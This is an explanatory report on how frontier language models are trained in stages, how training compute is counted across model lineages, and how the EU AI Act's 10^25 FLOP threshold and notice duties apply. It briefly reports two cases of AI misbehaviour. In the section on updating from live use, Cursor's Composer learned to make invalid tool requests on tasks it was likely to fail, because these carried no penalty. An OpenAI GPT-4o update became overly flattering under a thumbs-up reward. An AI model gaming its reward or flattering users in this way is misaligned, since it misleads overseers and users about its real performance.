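The warmup-stable-decay schedule removes this dependence. The developers of MiniCPM, a family of small Chinese language models, gave it that name in 2024. It has three phases:

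1. In the warm-up, the rate rises from near zero to its peak, usually over a few thousand steps.
2. In the stable phase, the rate stays at the peak for as long as the developer wants.
3. In the decay, the rate falls to a small fraction of the peak. In the MiniCPM experiments, a decay lasting about 10% of training was enough.

The first two phases do not depend on the total length of the run. A developer can save a checkpoint late in the stable phase, run the decay on a copy, and release the result. It can then return to the saved checkpoint and continue training at the peak learning rate.

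Suppose the main process reaches 10 trillion tokens and the developer spends another trillion on a decay, producing a model trained on 11 trillion. The developer then continues the main process to 20 trillion and runs a second decay of 2 trillion, producing a model trained on 22 trillion. The whole project used 23 trillion tokens' worth of computation, because the two models share their first 10 trillion. The main process need not have a planned end, although the training of each finished model still does. The decay is also a convenient time for mid-training, because selected data strongly influences the model while its weights are settling.

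DeepSeek trained V4-Flash, its smaller V4 model, on this schedule at large scale. The learning rate rose for 2,000 steps, stayed at 2.7 × 10^-4 for most of the 32 trillion tokens, and fell to a tenth of that near the end. DeepSeek has not said that it branched several models from the flat part or that it intends to resume training from there. The schedule makes open-ended training possible, but a developer may choose it simply to postpone deciding when to stop.

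Warmup-stable-decay has not displaced the older cosine schedule. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* used a cosine schedule for pre-training, and each of its two main mid-training stages ended with a separate learning-rate decay. Moonshot used warmup-stable-decay for K2 but went back to a cosine schedule for K3.

### OpenAI Five and the cost of never starting again

The best-known case of one long, changing training run is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 and predates today's language models. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning from June 2018 to April 2019, when it beat the reigning world champions. During that time, the company changed the neural network and the information it received, and moved to new versions of the game as the publisher released them.

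Such changes would normally mean restarting training, so the engineers developed a technique they called surgery, which converts the old network's weights into weights for the new one. They set the added connections so that the larger network at first behaved exactly like the smaller one, then continued training. They performed more than twenty surgeries during the project. OpenAI's 2019 paper on the system estimated that restarting after every major change would have extended the project from 10 months to 40.

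To see how much continuing the original run had hurt performance, OpenAI then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final network and game version and no surgeries. Rerun took two months and about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, compared with 6.7 × 10^22 for the original run, and won more than 98% of its games against the original system. Surgery had saved time while the design was still changing, but once the design was settled, training from scratch could produce clearly better weights.

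Later language models suggest a similar trade-off. DeepSeek kept training the base model of its V3 generation through 2025, then changed the architecture for V4. The smaller V4 base model outperformed the latest V3-generation base on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own comparison, although it uses 13 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion. Moonshot AI has a comparable reason for replacing K2. *Kimi K3* (2026), its launch announcement, credits a new architecture and better training methods with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient with compute. As long as designs keep improving at this rate, developers have a strong incentive to abandon old weights every year or so.

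Very long training runs are unattractive because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods, and may overtake one that started earlier. Erben and colleagues consider it unlikely that a run will ever exceed a year.

### Two open lineages

A lineage is a chain of models in which each model after the first starts from the weights of an earlier one. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish enough detail to trace theirs. The compute figures below are calculated as C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. They exclude post-training and the extra operations that long contexts require.

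| Release | Starting weights | Tokens in this stage | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | New | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (August 2025) | V3 base model | 0.84 trillion | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (September 2025) | V3.1-Terminus | 0.95 trillion | 2.1 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | New (inferred) | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
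| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | New (inferred) | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | New | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | K2 base model | About 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | New (inferred) | Not in the launch announcement | Unknown |

Each time DeepSeek extended its base model with continued pre-training, it added only about 6% to the compute of the original run. Most of the growth in compute came in post-training. Post-training V3 took about 5,000 of 2.8 million chip-hours, or 0.2%. A year later, DeepSeek reported that post-training for V3.2 had used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training. Moonshot instead nearly doubled the total compute in its model lineage with a single stage of continued pre-training.

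Moonshot also released several versions with less additional training. Its collection page, *Kimi-K2* (2025), lists the base model, two versions tuned to follow instructions, and a reasoning model called K2 Thinking. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) includes two more releases, K2.6 and K2.7-code, in its comparison. Their names suggest that they build on K2.5, though version numbers are weak evidence of this.

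The claim that V4 and K3 were trained from scratch is also an inference, but a much safer one. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with V3's 671 billion, and a different attention mechanism, the part of a network that relates tokens to one another. Its training began with a warm-up and short texts, as a new model's would. It took mainly design from V3, including how the network divides work among its parts and much of the post-training procedure. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's study notes on Moonshot's technical report, adds that the company trained even the image-processing component from scratch, whereas the approach used for K3's predecessor would have started with an existing one.

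Both new base models are close to a regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP. On this simple estimate, V4-Pro's pre-training used about 3% less than that, so post-training could push the total above the threshold. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token and would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot used roughly that many for K2, so K3 has probably crossed it.

A lineage can pass from one company to another. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model by training Kimi K2.5 further. A developer can therefore begin a large stage of training without having planned or paid for the earlier ones.

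### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

The leading American companies release models even more often but publish much less about the models' origins. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and had released versions 5.1 to 5.6 by mid-July 2026, an average of at least one every two months. Anthropic's Opus line went from 4.5 in November 2025 to 4.8 by July 2026, when the company also offered a model called Fable 5. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the following February.

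Google discloses the most about which earlier models its new ones are built on. Its model card for Gemini 3 Pro states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one, while the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro names Gemini 3 Pro as its basis. Neither card gives the number of tokens or the amount of compute used in each stage, and the Gemini 3.1 Pro card does not make clear whether Google resumed training from the base model or from the finished product. Anthropic does not usually disclose whether successive Claude models share a base model.

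OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes the kinds of training data and the use of reinforcement learning but does not identify a base model or give a token count or compute figure. It also shows that models change outside the numbered releases. The card compares GPT-5.5 with the latest versions of earlier models and warns that the earlier models' scores may therefore differ from those published at launch. It also says that OpenAI was using a version of GPT-5.5 internally before the weights were final.

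Observers outside OpenAI have tried to infer the missing history from prices, stated knowledge cut-offs and tests of each model's knowledge of events in particular months. Models with the same base should have knowledge that ends at about the same date. On this evidence, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably share one original pre-training run, which would have supported OpenAI's main products for about a year and a half. GPT-5.5 appears to have a new and larger base. The observers disagree about whether GPT-5.2 has a new base, partly because mid-training on recent data can move a model's cut-off without one.

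Based on the pattern of releases, some observers suggest that OpenAI gives each new base model just enough reinforcement learning to overtake the last model, then releases stronger versions as it adds more. If so, a new base model would look like an ordinary update from outside, and a large gain might come months after pre-training had finished. OpenAI has not confirmed this account, and all the evidence for it is indirect.

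### Updating from live use

The clearest departure from discrete training runs is in coding products. In September 2025 Cursor described how it trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The company releases a checkpoint, records which suggestions users accept, updates the weights and releases the result. A cycle took one and a half to two hours.

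Cursor's example of a reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when the model suggests nothing. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor updates the model so often because the method needs data from the current version. Records of an older version's suggestions do not reliably show how the new one should change. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

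In March 2026 Cursor reported using the same approach for Composer, a more capable model that carries out whole programming tasks, with a cycle of about five hours. The company tests each version for loss of quality before releasing it. The way users' reactions are converted into rewards can still cause problems. At first Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a software tool. The model then learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because these carried no penalty. Cursor noticed this and began counting such requests as failures.

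Composer shows that frequent updating is not confined to small autocomplete models. But programmers accept, reject or undo a model's work within minutes, which gives Cursor unusually quick and plentiful feedback. General chatbots seem to learn from their users in larger and less frequent batches. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch. The latest added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. *DeepSeek-V4* lists online learning, in which a model learns continuously from new experience, among its directions for future research.

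### Which stages still have clear edges

Pre-training a new base model still has a clear beginning. The developer settles on an architecture, commits many chips and starts from fresh weights. The end is usually clear too, because the learning rate has to fall before the model is ready for use, but the size of the run can change along the way. SK Telecom, a South Korean company, planned its A.X K2 model around a fixed budget of about 70 days on 512 chips. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) records that the first stage ended after 6.4 trillion of about 8 trillion scheduled tokens, while the later stages ran in full, so the company used about a sixth fewer tokens than scheduled across all stages. When a run has a fixed time budget like this, its end date is easier to predict than the compute it will use.

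Continued pre-training and mid-training also have fairly clear start and end points, since each stage starts from a chosen checkpoint and often ends with its own learning-rate decay. But they can begin at shorter notice. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer reusing an existing model does not have to design an architecture and may need fewer trial runs, which eliminates much of the usual planning period.

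The start and end of reinforcement learning are harder to identify. A developer can alternate between subjects, train several specialist models at once and continue after a release, and the stopping point often depends on the product schedule. With distillation, the final student model has a definite training run, but its abilities depend on teacher models trained earlier. Updating a model from live use has no planned end. Each update cycle is a distinct piece of training, but it is far too small to justify sending regulators a notice every few hours.

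Erben and colleagues called discrete runs the standard in 2025, based on limited public information and informal conversations with company staff. Later evidence supports this for new base models. They also noted that compute thresholds would fail altogether if companies kept a base model and improved it through post-training with little compute, but they saw no sign of this at the time. DeepSeek moved partly in that direction during 2025, then trained a new base model with about three times the compute of the old one. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes Moonshot as arguing that open developers have neglected pre-training and must scale it up again alongside reinforcement learning.

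The assumption that a company does only one or two frontier runs a year is therefore still plausible for new base models, but it is wrong for releases and can be wrong for large stages of training. A rule that required notice only when a developer started training a new base model would have covered Kimi K2 and K3 but not K2.5, even though K2.5 nearly doubled the compute used in its lineage.

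## Counting training compute across many stages

Kimi K2.5 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, counting only the stage that Moonshot added to the K2 base model, and about 6 × 10^24 FLOP counting the base model too. Both figures are correct, so a compute threshold needs a rule about which stages to add together. The developer also needs a way to measure the compute used in each stage on a cluster that may have grown between stages.

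### Adding up periods on a growing cluster

The 6PD estimate works from a model's design. A developer can also work from its hardware records, using a formula in the European Commission's guidelines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H one chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation. If N changes, the developer applies the formula to each period in which N was constant and adds the results.

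The Commission accepts either method, provided that the developer documents its assumptions and judges the estimate to be accurate within 30%. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so that margin is tighter than it looks. The researchers propose that developers report both figures and use the geometric mean. A large gap between the two would also be a sign to a regulator that something was missing.

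Consider an invented developer that trains on 50,000 H100 chips for 30 days, 100,000 for the next 30 and 200,000 for the last 30, always at 40% utilisation. At the H100's peak speed, the first period comes to

50,000 × (30 × 86,400) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Period | Chips | FLOP in the period | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–30 | 50,000 | 5.1 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 |
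| Days 31–60 | 100,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Days 61–90 | 200,000 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 |

The running total passes 10^25 FLOP after 5.9 days and 10^26 FLOP after 44.3 days. Assuming that the final count of 200,000 chips ran for the full 90 days would give 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 71% too high.

### One lineage, three answers

Suppose the developer starts releasing models before day 90. After 40 days, it copies the weights and spends 10^25 FLOP post-training the copy while the main process continues. It does the same after 60 and 90 days. The compute attributed to each release depends on what the rule counts.

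| Release | Whole lineage | Only work since the last release | Only pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branched off on day 40 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| Branched off on day 60 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Branched off on day 90 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 |

If the rule counts compute across the whole lineage, the day-40 release stays just under 10^26 FLOP and the other two exceed it. If it counts only compute used since the last release, the day-60 release counts for less than both the threshold and the day-40 release, even though it has had far more training. Under that second rule, a developer could stay under the threshold indefinitely by releasing often enough, however capable its models became.

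Counting only pre-training puts every release on the same side of 10^26 FLOP as the whole-lineage rule does, but only because post-training is small here. If the developer had spent 2 × 10^25 FLOP on post-training the day-40 release, the whole-lineage total would have been 1.05 × 10^26, while the pre-training total would still have been 8.5 × 10^25. A pre-training-only rule would also have to define pre-training. If it excluded everything after the first 30 days as continued pre-training, all three releases would count as 5.1 × 10^25.

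The day-40 release is also too close to the compute threshold to be sure whether it exceeds it. Utilisation of 43% instead of 40% would put it above the threshold, and a 30% margin around its total runs from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.24 × 10^26.

The faster compute grows from stage to stage, the less the earlier stages matter. When each stage uses twice the compute of the one before, as in this example, the earlier stages together use less than the latest one, so counting the whole lineage less than doubles the figure. For K2.5, counting the lineage roughly doubles the figure. The increase can be much larger for a company that starts from another developer's model.

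### A published count

Thomson Reuters did that when it built a model for legal, tax and news work on top of Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) applies the Commission's hardware formula to each stage of the larger version. All the work ran on Nvidia B200 chips.

| Stage | Chips | Duration | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
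| Continued pre-training | 128 | 11.8 days | 85% | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 64 | 16 hours | 66% | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, first stage | 208 + 32 | 2.7 days | 35% | 4.3 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning, second stage | 224 + 32 | 5.7 days | 56% | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Total | | | | 4.6 × 10^23 |

During reinforcement learning, the extra 32 chips ran other AI models that graded the answers. Chen and colleagues count these chips as separate blocks, which add about 6% to the total.

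Utilisation is the least reliable number in this calculation. The team measured it on a smaller model and applied it to the larger one, with an uncertainty of 16.5 percentage points for the first stage of reinforcement learning. The 85% figure for continued pre-training is far above the usual 20% to 60%. If the team had assumed 30% throughout, the total would have been less than half as large. In its estimates of companies' research spending, Epoch AI assumes only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, because generating answers keeps chips less busy than updating weights does. A developer that applied its pre-training utilisation to every stage could therefore make an error much larger than the Commission's 30% margin.

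The total covers only the training that Thomson Reuters added. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion parameters per token, but the number of tokens it was trained on is uncertain. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report that compares several models' training compute, assumes that the Qwen3.5 family was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the number reported for the previous generation. On that assumption, the base model took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times as much as the added training. Chen and colleagues conclude that their model is well below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and this is probably right even with the base model included. Alibaba would have had to train the base model on about 94 trillion tokens for the combined compute to exceed the threshold.

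Developers often can't do even this, because the earlier stages are poorly documented. The comparison in *Limite 1B* counts different stages for different models. Its figure for one rival model covers a trillion tokens of mid-training but omits the earlier pre-training, while its figure for Limite 1B omits reinforcement learning. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 open models and found that only two disclosed the compute of the final training fully enough to meet a standard transparency criterion. It also found that, between successive releases in the same model family, developers dropped a compute disclosure ten times and added one six times.

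### What four sets of rules include

Besides the stages that lead directly to the final model, a developer spends compute on generating training data, training teacher models for distillation, and trying out versions that it later abandons. Four documents propose how to treat this compute. One is the *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute (2024) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) is largely a reply to that brief, arguing that its recommendations would leave loopholes. The other two are the study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre and the annex to the Commission's guidelines.

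| | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Count it unless the data are public | Count it only if it depends on the model's current state | No rule | Count it unless others released it openly |
| Distillation | Leave out the teacher's training | Count running a fixed teacher, but not training it | No rule | Count the teacher's training too |
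| Discarded branches | Leave out failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Inherited weights | Count the training behind them | Count a shared base once; if several models become one, usually count the largest | Count all parts if the developer trains them further together | Count them unless they are another developer's open release |

These differences can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose that, for the day-40 release, the invented developer also spent 10^25 FLOP on private but reusable synthetic data, 3 × 10^25 on training a teacher and 2 × 10^25 on branches it abandoned. If we ignore the small amount of compute used to run the teacher, the total is still 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP under the rules of Erben and colleagues, but 1.05 × 10^26 under the Commission's rules and 1.55 × 10^26 under those of Casper and colleagues.

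### The reasons behind the rules

The Commission starts from the principle that developers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find the ten. Publicly accessible synthetic data are exempt, since a developer may be unable to tell them from other public text. Erben and colleagues would go further and exempt any synthetic data that another project could reuse. They compare such data to human writing, whose production nobody counts, and doubt that an auditor could identify such data in a dataset. They concede that the preamble to the AI Act supports counting the compute used to generate them.

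Their exception for data tied to the model's current state covers a lot of compute. They give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing one move by search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took only about 10^11, so counting only weight updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. The same problem is milder in reinforcement learning for language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each answer, another through a reference copy of the model, and the usual training calculation. If the models are the same size, that makes 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 operations per parameter for each token, of which the training calculation accounts for only six.

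The rules differ more sharply on distillation. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from the reasoning model R1. Its developer reported a direct cost of less than $6 million, which left out the cost of training R1. A student model can gain a lot from its teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues argue, however, that nobody knows how to translate a teacher's training compute into improvements in the student. The Commission gives no reason for exempting the teacher's compute. The exemption could matter for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was already close to 10^25 FLOP before DeepSeek distilled expert models into it.

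The Frontier Model Forum argues against counting discarded branches because the final model does not explicitly include what the developer learned from them. The Commission similarly exempts compute that helps only by teaching the developer's staff. Casper and colleagues reply that developers often train several versions and release the best one, so the discarded versions helped them find it. They also expect companies to move work into whatever category a rule exempts. The amounts are large, since final runs account for only a minority of research compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included. Whether a rule counts experiments can therefore change which of two models ranks higher in compute.

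Discarded work is hard to count in full because, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, one experiment may inform several later models. A regulator would need a way to divide the experiment's compute among those models, or would count it several times. The narrower rules avoid this by counting only work whose output ended up in the weights or the training data. This seems to make them more workable for a threshold that applies to a single model, though less informative about the company's effort as a whole.

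The disagreement over inherited weights is about fairness as well as measurement. Casper and colleagues exempt other developers' open models because their history is often impossible to trace. They also reason that anyone can use these models, so the capability they provide is a minimum available to all. They suggest an exception for a developer's own recent open releases, such as those from the previous six months, so that a company can't remove a base model from its count by publishing it. The exemption would still leave out most of the compute behind the Thomson Reuters model.

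Erben and colleagues worry more about overcounting. If a developer combined ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, they would normally count the result as 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, because combining models adds much less capability than the sum suggests. They accept that regulators might have to change this rule if developers abused it. The Commission's annex would count the training of all ten models. This problem doesn't arise when each stage continues from a single earlier model, so adding up the stages is easier to defend in that case.

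Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a threshold does not discourage it. Erben and colleagues oppose exemptions based on purpose because safety training often also makes a model more capable. Casper and colleagues anticipate this problem and would require a justification that an auditor could check.

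An earlier proposal, broader than any of these rules, would count every computation in a model's causal history back to September 2021. This includes the base models it came from, the models that generated any of its training data, and those models' own inputs. Developers would not have to trace data that provably existed before that date. The rule would settle most arguments about what to include, but recent web text contains output from many companies' models, and no developer could find out how much compute went into all of them. Two unrelated models trained on the same web pages would also share much of their total, so the totals would be a poor measure of how the models differ.

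### Whether one FLOP is worth another

All of these rules add up the operations they include, giving each one equal weight. In 2025 Epoch AI, writing with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, objected that a FLOP of reasoning training (mainly reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through problems step by step) may add much more capability than a FLOP of pre-training. Their main example was o1-high, an OpenAI reasoning model that they thought was probably built on GPT-4o. It scored 77% on graduate-level science questions and 95% on difficult mathematics problems, compared with 48% and 50% for GPT-4o. They estimated that the extra training used less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and argued that the same amount of further pre-training would have made almost no difference.

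The comparison overstates the gain from training, because o1-high also used more compute on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that this stage used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. If the lower estimate of 3.75% is right, the gain per FLOP was even larger.

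OpenAI's later choices fit the objection. Epoch AI says GPT-5 used less training compute because OpenAI put more effort into post-training, where extra compute brought better returns at the time. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in an industry newsletter, likewise attribute the major gains of the preceding months to growth in reinforcement learning.

But the advantage probably shrinks as reinforcement learning grows. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* concludes from OpenAI's published charts that reinforcement learning compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute to produce the same gain. In the o1 chart, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a gain that needs 100 times more inference compute would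 need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

Such multiples require little extra compute only while the stage is small. Increasing reinforcement learning from 0.1% to 10% of pre-training compute takes about a tenth of the compute of a pre-training run, but another hundredfold increase would take about as much as ten full runs. One FLOP of reasoning training might therefore be worth many FLOP of pre-training in one model and less than one in another.

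The evidence for the exact rate is weak. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis and that the estimate rests on few data points. It also cites a smaller study in which one reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with compute as another. A regulator therefore can't correct the sum by multiplying reinforcement learning compute by a fixed factor, because the right factor would depend on the method and the size of the stage, and would soon be out of date.

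Epoch AI still considers training compute a useful first filter. For that purpose, a breakdown by stage is more informative than a better-weighted total. Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that an auditor could check. A regulator could then notice an unusually large reinforcement learning stage in a model with a modest total, or recalculate old totals after the rules change.

To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues would instead let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of the compute. They give an example of a stage this could miss, in which the research institute AllenAI trained a 405-billion-parameter model on pairs of better and worse answers. The stage raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2 and used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's total compute. Their rules would still let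 a regulator ask for details of such a stage, but the regulator would first have to know it existed.

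## The EU AI Act: notice before training and duties over a model's lifetime

The EU AI Act uses training compute to decide which models fall under its strictest rules, but most of the duties last as long as the model is in use. The planned training run therefore matters mainly at the start, when a company has to give notice. After that, the difficulty is deciding which later versions count as the same model.

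### What happens at 10^25 FLOP

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has such capabilities. The provider of a model with systemic risk, the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

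A provider can contest the presumption. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider, whose duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The provider cannot rely on safety measures, because the Commission assesses what the model could do without them. If the Commission accepts the provider's case, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially, as they may if the provider keeps training the model.

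The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, using criteria in an annex to the Act. This matters for models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pre-training used about 3% less compute than the threshold.

### Notice before the model exists

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". According to Recital 112, in the Act's preamble, a provider can know in advance because training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources".

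The Commission infers from this that a provider should estimate a model's cumulative compute before starting what it calls the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider sends in the figure, to two significant digits, and describes how it made the estimate. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring the model's actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life.

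This monitoring duty is the part of the notice rules best suited to training in stages. Kimi K2 took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the continued pre-training that produced K2.5 brought the total to 5.9 × 10^24. Moonshot did not have to give notice at either stage. A third stage of 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP would be less than half the threshold of 10^25 on its own, but Moonshot would have to give notice because the total would pass the threshold.

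The two-week deadline does not guarantee that the Commission hears about a run before it starts. The period begins when the provider knows that the model will cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which 100,000 H100 chips can reach in about 70 hours. A company that decided on such a run shortly before starting it could finish training within the two weeks. The Act also requires notice "without delay", so the company arguably should have acted sooner. The deadline is early enough for a run that lasts months.

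### When a provider can be said to know

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues consider each of the six steps from infrastructure planning to the end of training as a possible time for notice. Earlier notice gives the regulator more time but a less reliable figure.

| Time of notice | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | Most time for the regulator to prepare | Compute is still very uncertain |
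| Architecture design | Early notice with basic specifications | The estimate is still rough |
| Scaling experiments | The estimate rests on trial results | Methods may still change |
| Commitment of chips | A reliable estimate before most of the spending | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | The provider can measure actual use | The provider has already committed its resources |
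| End of training | The exact figure | Too late for prevention |

Erben and colleagues prefer notice at the fourth point, when the provider commits the chips. In their table, this commitment comes at most two weeks before training, but their summary suggests three to four weeks' warning. They would have the provider send a fuller report when training ends and another when the model is final.

They would also ask for more information than the Commission does, including the chips assigned to each phase, the expected utilisation, a timetable, and the shortest and longest durations the provider is considering. The two durations would help when a provider has not decided when to stop training. If its chips perform 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day and it plans to train for between 60 and 100 days, the total will be between 9 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A single estimate could fall on either side of the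 10^25 FLOP threshold, but the range would show the regulator that the run might cross it.

It is unclear whether the provider in this example must notify the Commission. The Commission expects notice once a provider can reasonably foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely", but does not specify a probability. Erben and colleagues had asked for a clear standard on this point.

### Notice when training has no planned end

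The preferred notice point exists only if the provider commits chips to a definite run. For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest that a provider give notice when it commits to a training regime projected to cross the threshold within a set period. They do not specify how long that period should be, although its length makes a large difference.

Suppose a provider has a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and decides to keep updating it at 5 × 10^23 FLOP a month. The total will reach 10^25 after eight months. If the projection covers a year, the provider must give notice when it adopts the plan. If it covers six months, the provider owes no notice then, and the projected total reaches 10^25 only two months later, when there may be no new decision to prompt a report. The proposal therefore needs either a long projection period or a duty to repeat the projection regularly.

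The Commission's guidelines do not adopt the proposal, but the monitoring duty serves part of the same purpose. A provider that tracks its expected compute should know in advance that it will cross the threshold, even if it never makes one large commitment. But the duty relies on the provider's own forecast, so a company that plans only a month ahead can honestly report that it does not expect to cross the threshold, and can keep reporting this until shortly before it does.

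### One model for its whole life

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run. Any later development by or on behalf of the same provider, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers refine, merge and distil models in ways that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

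Under this definition, a provider's duties continue through every update to the model. The provider must keep the technical documentation current. If it trains the model further on new data, it must also revise the public summary of training data every six months, or sooner if the change is significant, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must assess risk continuously, with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before key decisions.

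A single notice also seems to cover all later training of the same model. If a provider notifies the Commission of a model expected to take 2 × 10^25 FLOP and later trains it to 2 × 10^26, the Commission still treats it as the same model, which has already crossed the threshold. The EU relies on continuous risk assessment to catch the growth. This suits frequent releases because the provider doesn't have to file a new notification for each one, but the Commission gets no automatic warning when a provider increases an existing model's training compute tenfold.

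### Whether continued pre-training starts a new model

A provider that pre-trains again from fresh weights has a new model. It is less clear whether a second stage of broad training that starts from existing weights also produces one. The Commission defines the large pre-training run as the "foundational" run, conducted on a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. It says that smaller experiments may come before this run and that fine-tuning or other post-training may follow, but it does not list continued pre-training as either an earlier or a later step.

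Kimi K2.5 could count as a new model or as part of K2's lifecycle. Its second training stage was almost as large as the first, and Moonshot calls it pre-training in its report. If any broad training on that scale is foundational, K2.5 is a new model. But the stage started from the K2 base model, and the Commission counts "any subsequent development" by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle. The second reading fits the wording better, because "foundational" suggests the run on which the rest is built.

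Taken literally, however, that reading sets no limit on how much a company can train a model before it counts as a new one. A company could train a small model, then add a hundred times as much compute over several years, and still have the same model. Solar Open 2, which began from selected weights of its predecessor in a changed architecture, would be hard to classify. The Commission says it will assess cases individually, and its guidelines do not bind companies or the Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act.

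The answer determines whether the provider must give a separate notice and write separate documentation. For some models, it also determines when the rules begin to apply. It doesn't affect whether a model crosses 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission counts the compute used to produce inherited weights in either case.

### Models released before August 2025

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission states that this covers such models throughout their lifecycle. Models still in training on 2 August 2025 get no extension. The Commission expected providers that were training models with systemic risk on that date to notify it within two weeks.

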